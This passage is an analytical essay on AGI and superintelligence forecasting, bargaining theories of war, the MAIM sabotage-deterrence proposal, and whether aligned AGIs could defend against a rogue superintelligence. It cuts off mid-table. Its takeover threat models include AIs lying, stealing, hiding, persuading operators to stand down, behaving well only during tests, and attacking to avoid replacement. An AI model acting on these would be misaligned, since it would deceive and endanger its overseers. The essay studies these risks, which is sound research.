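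Beyond that, detailed scenarios are often the best that forecasters can offer. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021. He meant to continue it to AGI and beyond, but says he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. *AI 2027* does continue to superintelligence, though he and his co-authors described themselves as "highly uncertain". Their uncertainty should be greatest after superhuman AI appears, because of Vingean uncertainty and because the timing is so sensitive to r.

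A detailed scenario is also unlikely to come true even if every step in it is plausible. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only an 11 per cent chance. Scenarios are more useful for working out how events might affect each other and which early signs to watch for than for prediction.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. A convincing forecast of mass unemployment might lead a government to restrict automation, and the forecast would then look wrong because people had believed it. Financial markets react much faster. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* quotes a Preseen co-founder as saying that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts. If many funds trade on the same forecast, their trades move the prices it predicted.

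In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should prepare to react quickly to unforeseeable effects instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction", an approach they call resilience. Nielsen agrees that people have usually dealt with new technologies by solving problems as they appeared, as they did when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. But he thinks this works only if AI improves slowly enough for institutions to keep up. Resilience therefore still requires at least a forecast of how quickly the dangers will arrive.

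### Why experts disagree

Nielsen thinks experts disagree about the dangers of superintelligence mainly because they differ in how much evidence they need to be convinced, and in how far they trust simple models and rough arguments. He doesn't think self-interest is the main reason, since many of the people who worry about the dangers have given up large sums of money, and those who dismiss the dangers would also want to survive.

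He compares the dispute to early climate science. At the start of the 20th century, the leading scientists Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether people could warm the planet, because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and better models and more observations did not produce today's consensus until the 1980s and 1990s.

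Research on superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models, and Nielsen thinks detailed models will be harder to build than they were for the climate, because a superintelligence might do something decisive that people could not have predicted. The models may also be harder to improve through observation. Climate scientists could compare theirs with measurements of the existing climate, but nobody can observe a superintelligence's effects until someone has built one.

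## How AGI and superintelligence would change the causes of war

Governments would have to decide how to respond to a rival's superintelligence before anyone had seen what one could do. Even if every AI did what the government running it intended, so that any war was between groups of people, AI could make war more or less likely. Theories of why wars happen suggest that AGI and superintelligence would affect that likelihood in different ways.

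### Why a deal usually beats a war

War destroys lives and wealth, so two rational sides should prefer to agree in advance on roughly the result that fighting would bring. The political scientist James Fearon examined why they sometimes fail to in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995).

Suppose countries A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 0.1. Both then expect 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting, so any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both. In general, both sides prefer a deal to war if

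*A's chance of winning − A's cost < A's share < A's chance of winning + B's cost*

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their combined costs of fighting. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of winning, which superintelligence could greatly increase. If the prize became ten times as valuable and war was no more destructive, each side's cost would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and A's share would have to lie between 0.49 and 0.51. AGI might also lower the costs of war itself, because its operator can copy it for little money and a war fought over computer networks might kill fewer people. A narrower range makes negotiation harder, but there is still a deal that both sides prefer to war.

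Jackson and Morelli (2009) argue in *The Reasons for Wars* that rational sides go to war only if the costs are not overwhelming and something prevents a deal. They list five possible obstacles to a deal. The sides may have different information, or no way to enforce an agreement. The prize may be impossible to divide. Leaders may gain from a war that harms their people, and in disputes with many parties, some group may be able to block every deal. AI could make leaders' interests matter more, because an army of AIs aligned with a ruler would not refuse orders as human soldiers can. Fearon finds the problems of information and enforcement the most convincing explanations, and AI could affect both.

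### When one side is about to become stronger

Suppose A is about to build an AGI that will raise its chance of winning a war against B from 0.5 to 0.95, and that each side would lose 0.1 of the disputed value by fighting. Once it has the AGI, A can expect 0.85 from a war, so B can get at most 0.15 in a deal. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4. A would like to promise B a larger permanent share, but nobody could force A to keep that promise once it was stronger. This commitment problem can lead B to attack even though both sides would prefer a lasting even split.

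A could try to compensate B before the balance shifts. Suppose the prize produces the same income every year, and each side values next year's income 10 per cent less than this year's. This year's income is then worth a tenth of the whole prize. Even if A gives B all of this year's income and settles for 0.85 of the income in later years, B gets only about 0.24 of the prize's total value.

In Fearon's model, where A later takes as much as it can get, B attacks if

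*d × A's later chance − A's present chance > B's cost × (1 − d)²*

Here d is the value of the next period's income relative to this period's, and the cost is in units of one period's income. In the example, d is 0.9 and B's cost is one year's income, so B attacks if A's chance is about to rise above roughly 0.57. A faster shift leaves A less time to buy peace. If the change takes a month instead of a year, A has only a month's income to offer in advance, and B attacks if A's chance is about to rise above roughly 0.505. Countries have often tolerated larger shifts than these, so the comparison matters more than the exact thresholds.

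The philosopher Simon Goldstein makes a similar point in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, citing later work by Fearon that suggests rational sides may still be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually. The speed of the step from AGI to superintelligence could therefore affect the risk of war as well as when superintelligence arrives.

The danger could also begin well before that date. An AGI that can do AI research is threatening partly because of what it might build next, and B would want to act while it still had a reasonable chance of winning. If B's leaders think that returns to research are above 1 and that A will soon have a superintelligence, they have the same reason to attack even if they are wrong.

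This motive seems to have been common in history but rarely decisive by itself. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the European great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing strength, but Fearon thinks this mainly made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes. In the late 1940s, some prominent Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up a nuclear arsenal, but the US government decided against it.

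Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism explains two other kinds of conflict. One is an attack made to gain the advantage of striking first. Suppose A would win with a chance of 0.65 if it struck first, but 0.35 if B did. Each side would then need at least 0.55 of the prize to keep the peace, and the two shares add up to more than the whole. AI could create such an advantage if it let one side hide inside the other's radar or communications before a war began. In a survey of research on war, Baliga and Sjostrom call fear of a first strike the Hobbesian trap and fear of an opponent's growing power the Thucydides trap.

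The other conflict concerns bargains that themselves change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. A treaty that limited one country's computer chips could have the same problem, because that country would have less power to resist the next demand.

### When the sides disagree about who would win

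War can also break out when neither side's strength is about to change, if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, and A believes it has a 0.9 chance of winning, A will want at least 0.8 of the prize to stay at peace. If B thinks A's chance is only 0.5, B will want at least 0.4. Together they want more than the whole prize, so no split satisfies both.

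| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Cost to each side | A's share in a possible deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | No deal |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The disagreement prevents a deal only if it is larger than the two sides' combined costs of war. If AI lowered those costs, smaller disagreements could prevent a deal.

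A could try to show B its evidence, but Fearon points out that each side has reasons to bluff or keep secrets. A weak country gains by seeming strong, and a strong one may lose its advantage by explaining how it plans to win. In an example from Jackson and Morelli, A is equally likely to be strong or weak, and B can't tell which. A has a three-quarters chance of victory if it is strong and a one-quarter chance if it is weak.

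If each side would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting, a strong A will insist on 0.65 of the prize. A weak A can pretend to be strong and demand the same. If B always agrees, it keeps 0.35, which is less than the 0.4 it would expect from going to war. B would do better than either by offering A only 0.15. A weak A would accept and a strong A would refuse, so B's expected share would be 0.5, but there would be a 50 per cent chance of war.

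Even a human-level AGI could create this problem. Spies can photograph tanks and count missiles, but they can't judge the quality of an AI from outside a data centre. Companies keep some of their most capable models for internal use, and a country could do the same. A public benchmark score wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to translate it into a chance of winning a war.

Superintelligence would make the odds of winning a war much harder to estimate. Military planners can imagine what a rival would do with an additional million competent engineers and hackers, because they have seen what such people can do. But a superintelligence might invent a weapon that nobody outside the project had thought of. If country A tested the weapon in secret, its leaders might be confident of winning while country B's leaders still thought the odds were even. Demonstrating the weapon might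 convince B's leaders, but it could also help them copy it or defend against it.

Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war. If two rivals, A and B, have no idea who would win and both put the odds at even, they can still agree on a split. They can also agree if B is sure that A would win, just as a club player doesn't dispute that a grandmaster will beat them. The most dangerous period may be soon after A builds a superintelligence, when A has a large advantage that B doesn't yet believe in.

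The two causes of war also affect how long the fighting lasts. Jackson and Morelli argue that a war caused by poor information can end fairly quickly, because the fighting reveals how strong each side is. A war over a commitment problem may last until one side wins or the costs become overwhelming. If B attacked to prevent A from ever having a superintelligence, learning more about A's current strength would not give B a reason to stop.

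### A slow step and a fast one

If the step from AGI to superintelligence is slow, several countries might have AGIs of similar ability for years. No country would be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others whatever they did, so there would be less reason for a preventive attack. Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that arms races over the quality of weapons are less likely to cause war than races over quantity, because a new invention can change who is ahead. It is unclear how well this applies to AI, because countries compete over both the quality of their algorithms and the number of their chips.

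A slow step to superintelligence could still bring much hostility short of open war. If AI systems could break into a rival's networks without leaving a trace, countries could not check whether others were keeping a promise not to do so. They might damage each other in many small ways, each too hard to prove or too minor to justify a military response. Over time, AI might help defenders more than attackers by finding and fixing weaknesses in their systems. But experts have misjudged this balance before, as when many expected the First World War to favour attackers and it favoured defenders instead.

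If the step is fast, the risk of war depends heavily on which country is ahead. If the strongest country is about to get a superintelligence first, its weaker rivals have a motive to attack but little hope of success. If a weaker country is about to overtake the strongest, the strongest has both a motive and the means to attack, although the weaker country's nuclear weapons may still deter it. Once one country has a decisive advantage, war may become unlikely because nobody can resist, and the peace would be on that country's terms.

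In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) imagines that an American AGI takes control of all US defences in 2030. Within 12 hours, a Chinese AGI concludes that it faces an almost certain threat and attacks. The two AIs destroy each other, along with most advanced technology. Zweibelson uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" for the same thing, so he leaves out the years in which countries might have human-level AGIs and still be able to negotiate. In his scenario the AIs also decide whether to go to war, so it doesn't show what human leaders would do with the same technology.

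### Why an AI aligned with one side doesn't protect the other

If A's government has an AGI aligned with it, B is safe only if A's intentions are good and stay good under later leaders. For example, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) says Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

In Fearon's model, B can have a reason to attack even if it understands A's motives perfectly, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime. A may not want to invade anyone but could still use its new strength to get better trade deals or settle old disputes in its favour.

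AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* observes that a state that keeps control of a superintelligence could threaten its rivals, while a state that loses control could endanger everyone, including itself. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop a state's superintelligence project in either case.

Better alignment could make rivals more worried about being dominated. If governments A and B both expect A to lose control of its AI, they share an interest in stopping its development. If they expect alignment to work, A has more reason to continue and B has more reason to fear the result. A superintelligence that nobody controls could still be worse for both, so this is not an argument against alignment research. But solving alignment would not solve the commitment problem, and an AI aligned at the human level may not stay aligned as it becomes more capable.

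There are good reasons to doubt that a human-level AGI would always lead to conflict. Earlier technologies also made some countries much stronger, and their neighbours did not usually go to war over new factories. A company could also sell its AGI to customers everywhere, which would spread the gains and leave the balance of power much as it was. These reasons are weaker if AI progress is very fast, because factories took decades to change the balance of power, and a government could cut off foreign customers just when the technology became decisive.

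### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal for managing these dangers is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. Under MAIM, if one country tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, and the threat of sabotage would deter such attempts.

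Sabotage could start with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would work against today's projects, which rely on fragile chip supply chains and on data centres that are hard to put underground. They want countries to say which activities would provoke a response, to let others check what they are doing, and to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic. They most want to deter fully automated AI research.

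In Fearon's terms, a country that leaves its AI projects open to sabotage gives its rivals a substitute for a promise to use a superintelligence kindly, because they don't have to trust the country if they can stop it from building one.

Whether sabotage is better for B than war depends on how reliable it is. Suppose, for illustration, that sabotage lowers B's payoff by 0.02 whether or not it works. Before that deduction, B gets half of the prize if sabotage works, because the odds stay even, and 0.15 if it fails and B finds out too late to fight. War gives B 0.4, so sabotage is better only if it works at least 77 per cent of the time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

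A country may also have good reasons to protect its AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that criminals and terrorists could use capable AI to cause a catastrophe, and say companies therefore need to keep dangerous models secure. Some of the measures that keep out thieves would also keep out saboteurs.

### Objections to the proposal

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. In their 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja say that automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. That is possible only with a fast intelligence explosion, for which the evidence is still mixed. If progress stays closer to its current pace, a lead of a few months may be worth little, and countries would have less reason to sabotage each other.

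Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND point out that a country loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might decide that it has nothing to lose by trying. In the example above, suppose sabotage works 90 per cent of the time. If A tries to build a superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of getting a share of at least 0.85 instead of 0.5, which raises its expected share by about 0.035. The threat of sabotage deters A only if the loss of its equipment and the risk of further escalation outweigh that gain.

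Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could be useful even against a determined country, because that country would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less risky methods. They add that refusing to negotiate would reveal the country's intentions. The extra expense is a benefit, but a country might also protect its data centres because it fears an unjustified attack.

The RAND researchers also worry that poor intelligence about a rival's project could lead a country to attack too early, and Jason Ross Arnold notes that rivals can't easily observe each other's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems. They are right that the motive for sabotage would exist without their proposal, but a policy of attacking when a project crosses a line could make false alarms more dangerous unless countries first agree on good ways to check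 whether a project has crossed it.

The claim that "escalation is unavoidable" between rational states that don't cooperate goes too far. In Fearon's model, a state attacks a rival only if the rival's power is about to grow by enough to outweigh the costs of war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient.

David Abecassis objects that automated research might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put this at months to years. Chan and colleagues' example supports them, with an intelligence explosion that lasts well over a year.

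It may be harder to tell when a country has crossed the line. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, and a foreign government would see far less. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that threats can work without precise lines, as they do in deterring cyberattacks on power grids. But the automation of research could happen gradually and in secret, which would make it harder to notice than a power cut.

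MAIM looks most useful for gaining time to reach inspection agreements, which Hendrycks and Khoja also want. It is much less convincing as a stable arrangement on its own, especially if the projects become easier to hide or defend.

### If the AI is a side in the war

Goldstein applies the same theory to a war between people and AIs that pursue their own goals. He thinks both main obstacles to a deal would be severe. People and AIs would have no earlier wars to learn from and might reason very differently about who would win. AIs would also keep improving, so people could not count on them to honour an agreement made while they were weaker.

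He adds a problem that concerns how wars escalate. Even enemies often respect limits, such as not using nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to do the same. Goldstein illustrates this with a game:

| | The other side fights a limited war | The other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a limited war | 0.4 | 0 |
| Fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The numbers are what a side gets from each choice. With these values, a side should limit the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies can spare each other's cities and civilians, but AIs may have neither, so people may have less to offer AIs in return for sparing theirs. Wars between human countries that use AI would keep most of the familiar limits. Data centres would be a difficult case, because some are in cities, and because countries have little experience of treating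 them as military targets.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow, which could also make war between human countries less likely. Some of his other ideas, such as giving AIs their own territory in Antarctica, make sense only if AIs are a separate side in a conflict.

He limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of strategic conflict would be irrelevant to a system dramatically stronger than people, just as they are irrelevant to people who step on anthills. The same limit applies when a superintelligence serves a human government. If government A is certain to defeat government B and would lose only 0.1% of the value of what they are fighting over by going to war, then B can get at most 0.1% of that value in a deal.

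## Whether an aligned AGI could hold off a superintelligence

People facing a hostile superintelligence might have aligned AGIs to help them, and would at first control most of the world's computers, factories and weapons. Researchers disagree about whether AGIs with these resources could stop a more capable AI that had fewer.

### Capability, alignment and resources

In the usual version of the question, an AGI that does what its operators intend faces a superintelligence that pursues its own goals. The two differ in capability and alignment, and probably also in resources such as chips, energy, money and human allies.

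Resources could decide a conflict even if neither side were more capable. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humans if they outnumbered them, had more resources and worked together. By contrast, a superintelligence that had just escaped from a laboratory might be far more capable than the AGIs hunting it, but it would have only the computers it could steal or rent.

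Alignment affects what an AI is willing to do. An AGI aligned with its operators won't poison a city's water to win, and it may have to wait for permission before it acts. An unaligned AI has neither restriction, whether it is a superintelligence or another AGI. If the superintelligence is aligned with a rival government, it also has people to protect, so some of the defending AGI's disadvantages disappear.

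### The case that defenders could cope

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered the idea that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent strategy to gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later how to use it.

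The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, because an extra mark is never a disadvantage. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

Christiano's version builds on an argument by Jessica Taylor, another AI researcher. Suppose an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people with aligned AIs control the other 99 per cent. Those people could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI. If each group can do whatever it does, each should end up with about as much influence as the unaligned AI, so people should keep about 99 per cent of the total.

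The argument requires each group to have an AI about as capable as the unaligned one. An AGI can't foresee a superintelligence's exact actions, so it may be able to copy a strategy only after seeing it, which is too late if the strategy is a surprise attack. It may also fail to understand the strategy. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, warned that people might be unable to copy a complex or subtle strategy because they don't understand it.

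Christiano also listed ways the assumption could fail. These are the ones that matter most in a conflict, with illustrations:

| Why copying could fail | Illustration | Would the problem remain if both AIs were equally capable? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to align | People can build a superintelligence but can align only an AGI | No |
| People are fragile | The attacker releases a plague that leaves machines unharmed | Yes |
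| People are open to persuasion | The attacker convinces the defender's operators to stand down | Partly, though the defender could warn them |
| The attacker is reckless | It accepts a high risk of destroying the planet for a chance to win | Yes |
| Some values give an advantage in bargaining | The attacker makes threats because it cares little about what a war would destroy | Yes |
| Human values drift | People's goals change over generations while the attacker's stay the same | Yes |
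| People care about the present | They spend resources on living well that the attacker would invest | Yes |

Christiano considered the difficulty of alignment the most important of these. It is also the only one that would pit an AGI against a superintelligence. Most of the others would handicap an aligned AI even against an equally capable opponent, so they would remain even if the defenders had their own superintelligence.

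Some of these handicaps are small. Christiano thought that people would suffer a one-time loss of influence from caring less about the long term, after which copying would work as before. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could destroy much of the future's potential value.

Wei Dai and Christiano disagreed more seriously about whether an AI can be both obedient and competitive. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it and shut it down. Wei Dai argued that a corrigible AI would defer to its users even when they were mistaken, and that an unaligned AI could exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that users could give broad instructions, such as to make money and ensure that they remain in control of it, and that the AI could then use everything it knew about which resources would be useful. Wei Dai objected that Christiano seemed to have narrow instructions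 in mind when he argued that a corrigible AI would be safe, and broad ones when he argued that it could compete.

An AGI with broad instructions would probably be a better defender, but its operators would have more trouble checking what it did. They could settle part of this tradeoff before a conflict by deciding which defensive actions the AGI may take without approval.

### The case that they could not

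Steven Byrnes reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). According to Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Byrnes concentrates on extremely destructive attacks that misaligned AGIs could make before society strengthens its defences, above all triggering a nuclear war. The attacker in this argument doesn't have to be a superintelligence.

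In a separate introduction to AI safety, Byrnes lists advantages that an out-of-control AGI would have over a well-behaved one. It could steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause pandemics or blackouts. It would also not have to coordinate many people with different beliefs and goals. In a comment quoting this list, Max Ra doubts that these advantages would outweigh the disadvantages, because people would be very hostile to any AGI they had not verified or had caught lying and stealing.

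An AI that still needed people to run its power stations and make its chips would harm itself by starting a nuclear war. This gives defenders some protection until machines can maintain themselves, but little against an AI that doesn't care whether it survives or wrongly thinks it no longer needs people.

Herd describes a danger that would remain even if every AGI obeyed its operators. He expects that developers will align the first AGIs to follow instructions, and that more and more groups will then acquire AGIs that can improve themselves. Someone could tell theirs to hide, build automated factories, become more intelligent and attack when it was ready. Herd thinks the first person to do this would probably win, and that the worst people would tend to act first because more ethical people would hesitate to risk mass destruction.

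One way to prevent this is what AI researchers call a pivotal act, a single decisive action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Herd thought a pivotal act would be difficult if AI improved slowly. A commenter pointed out that this conflicts with the claim that the first attack wins, because a winning attack must be able to stop rivals from building new AIs, and a well-meaning group could use the same abilities for a pivotal act. Herd accepted that the abilities were the same but thought good people would be slower to use them. He later concluded that the first groups to control AGIs would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one.

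Herd also thinks the world could survive for some time with a handful of superintelligences controlled by different governments. His argument is therefore mainly about how many groups have such systems and how easily one can hide. A secret factory needs land, materials and a lot of energy, and defenders with most of the world's resources could watch for all three. They would be much less likely to notice software running on stolen computers.

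Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes, says defence would fail if some way of fighting favoured attackers or the more intelligent side, and if someone could develop and use it cheaply or quietly. Tyre thinks both conditions are likely to hold, because an attacker can look for the weapon that suits it best. Suppose there are 20 possible kinds of attack, and the defender has an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each. An attacker that tried them all would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But one success might not win the war, and a failed attempt could reveal the attacker before it tried the next.

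Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a project that went from human-level AI to superintelligence in days or weeks would probably finish before any rival had started, and could then gain a decisive strategic advantage. Such an advantage would be much less likely if the step took years or decades.

Bostrom also considered whether the leader would use such an advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world with them. He thought a superintelligence might have fewer reasons to hold back, since it might not share people's moral objections, aversion to risk or difficulty coordinating.

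### How much skill a missing piece is worth

Chess provides some data on how far skill can make up for fewer resources. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal, whose chess rating is about 1100, played the program Stockfish 14, rated about 3550, with Stockfish missing some of its pieces from the start. The Elo formula gives titotal roughly a one-in-a-million chance of winning a normal game against it. Titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen. Stockfish won about half the games without its two bishops. It won nearly all of them without one rook, and titotal needed about 50 games to get a single win.

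These results overstate how easily a modest advantage in resources can beat an enormous advantage in skill, because Stockfish chooses moves that would be best against a perfect opponent and so misses chances to trick a weak one. Several people outside the main project for another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions of it to play with missing pieces. These versions avoid even exchanges and keep the position complicated. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that in fast games, a person now needs to be close to the strength of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against the version that plays without a queen.

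A weaker side's chances depend heavily on whether the stronger side has practised fighting from a bad position. A superintelligence that had only ever worked with a large company's resources might at first be bad at fighting without them.

The same article describes a slow-game tournament with prize money in November 2025. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, gives the results of faster matches against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the program gave up its queen in return for a knight:

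| Opponent | What the program gave up | Time for each player's moves | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 strong players, average rating 2166 | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 22 of 31 |
| The nine titled players among them | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 11.5 of 17 |
| Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 44.5 of 59 |
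| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 14 of 16 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 9.5 of 14 |
| Jeffery Xiong, blitz rating over 2700 | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | 14 of 34 |

Several grandmasters tried the queen-for-knight contest, but only Xiong came out ahead. According to Leela Chess Zero's estimates for slow games, a player needs a rating of about 2400 to break even when the program plays without a rook, and about 2600 when it plays without a knight. With an extra rook, people can beat a far stronger opponent, but only if they are already very good at chess.

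They also have to make few mistakes. The five people who won a rook-odds game in the tournament all scored at least 97 per cent for accuracy, which measures how closely a player's moves match a chess engine's. Some of the losers scored over 90 per cent. The program slowly reduced its disadvantage until one serious error by the human made the game close.

Thinking time mattered more than the choice of piece. The program performed about 600 Elo points better in fast rook-odds games than in slow ones, while the break-even ratings for a rook and a knight differ by only about 200. Nakamura lost 14 to 2 at knight odds with three minutes, but Kaufman, in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, thought those odds would be about fair for him with ten minutes plus five seconds a move. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin narrowly won a slow match at knight odds, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela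 Knight Odds Classical match*.

A superintelligence that thinks much faster than its opponents would effectively give them less time for each move. An aligned AGI could think faster than people, but it would lose much of that advantage if it had to wait for human approval.

Extra material is also worth more to better players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds programs, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an International Master, 600 to a good club player and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Similarly, an aligned AGI might get much more out of the world's resources than people could without it. Most of the chess results come from human opponents, so they may understate how well an AGI could defend.

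The ratings are rough because the tournament was small, many of its players were young and probably better than their ratings, and most of the other games were short. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* also warns that statistics from casual online games probably make the program look stronger than it is.

### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are firing and how effective each one is:

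*rate of A's losses = b × B*

*rate of B's losses = a × A*

A and B are the numbers of units on each side, and a and b are how effective each unit is. Under these equations, the two sides are evenly matched when

*a × A² = b × B²*

An extra unit helps its side in two ways, by adding to its fire and by giving the enemy one more target. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs units nine times as effective to be evenly matched. If the units are equally effective and 300 fight 100 until one side is gone, the larger side has about 283 left.

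The square law strongly favours defenders with more resources. In Christiano's example, the unaligned AI has 1 per cent of the world's resources and is outnumbered 99 to 1, so it would need to be about 9,800 times as effective per unit. If units can only fight one against one, a different law applies, and the AI would need to be just 99 times as effective. Neither figure shows how intelligent the AI would have to be, because nobody knows how much more effective a superintelligence would make a soldier, a drone or a computer chip.

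### What chess and Lanchester leave out

Titotal points out that the real world favours the more intelligent side more than chess does, because it has secrets, new technologies, far more possible strategies and people who change sides. But the less intelligent side could also start with an advantage much larger than a queen, especially if people discover a rogue AI early. An AI that depended on one data centre would find it hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm", as titotal writes.

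Both models also leave out theft and growth. An AI that breaks into a data centre can use the chips against their former owner, whereas a chess player can't use a captured rook. Suppose the defender starts with 75 per cent of the world's chips and the attacker with 25 per cent. If the attacker steals a third of the defender's chips, each side has half.

Faster growth can overcome an even larger disadvantage. If an attacker starts with 1 per cent of the resources and doubles them every month, while the defenders double theirs every two months, the attacker catches up in just over 13 months. It would have good reason to avoid fighting until then. The defenders' initial advantage would help only if they found the attacker early or could grow almost as fast.

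So the odds depend on things that neither model includes. Chess does show that neither much greater intelligence nor a large advantage in resources guarantees victory.

### Why the AGI might not catch up

An aligned AGI could try to match a superintelligence by improving itself. But it might be aligned only below some level of capability. With more computing power or more freedom to act, it could start to resist its operators or misinterpret what they want.

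In a conflict, the operators would be under pressure to go beyond that level anyway. Suppose each increase in power carries a 5 per cent risk of losing control. One increase may look acceptable if the alternative is defeat, but ten carry a total risk of about 40 per cent. Warning signs might help if the operators stopped to find the cause. But they might instead train the AI not to show those signs and carry on, because they expected a rival to do the same.

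An AGI that cared about staying aligned might refuse to improve itself for a similar reason. It would have to approve a successor more capable than itself, whose exact actions it could not foresee. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They used a simplified model in which AIs act on the basis of mathematical proofs:

1. An AGI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe.
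2. It can't check each action in advance, because it doesn't know which ones the successor will choose.
3. It can design the successor to act only after proving that an action is safe.
4. To rely on this design, the AGI must be able to prove that whatever the successor proves is true.

The last step fails if both AIs use the same system of logic. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system powerful enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. It therefore can't show in general that its own proofs are reliable, or those of a successor that uses the same system.

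The AGI could still approve a successor with a weaker logical system. But that successor would need its own successor to have an even weaker system, and each generation would be able to prove less. Fallenstein and Soares discuss ways around this, none of them fully satisfactory. If an AI trusts its successors too easily, for example, it can put off a task forever because it is always confident that a later version will do it.

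Real AIs don't need a proof before they act, and developers judge new models mainly by testing them. The theorem rules out only one kind of certainty, so an AGI could also rely on tests and accept a successor that was very probably safe. In practice, however, a more capable successor might recognise the tests and behave well only during them.

An unaligned AI would face the same problem, since it would also want its successors to share its goals. If it couldn't solve the problem, it might decide not to improve itself. But an attacker more willing to take the risk could get ahead, and a superintelligence that already existed would not have to take it again to defeat an AGI.

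### When the difference between AGI and superintelligence matters

If the step from AGI to superintelligence is slow, defenders would probably meet weaker attackers first. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) suggests that some misaligned AIs would attack before they were strong enough to win, either because they overestimated their abilities or because they expected their developers to replace them soon. People and aligned AGIs could learn from these attacks and fix the weaknesses they exposed. A later superintelligence might still be more capable than the defenders, but they would have prepared for it.

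A slow step also makes a lead less valuable. Suppose an attacker's software is three months ahead of the defender's, and each doubling of software efficiency makes a chip twice as effective in a conflict. That is a crude assumption, but with the square law it shows how much the speed of progress matters:

| Time it takes software efficiency to double | Attacker's advantage per chip | Chips the defender needs to break even |
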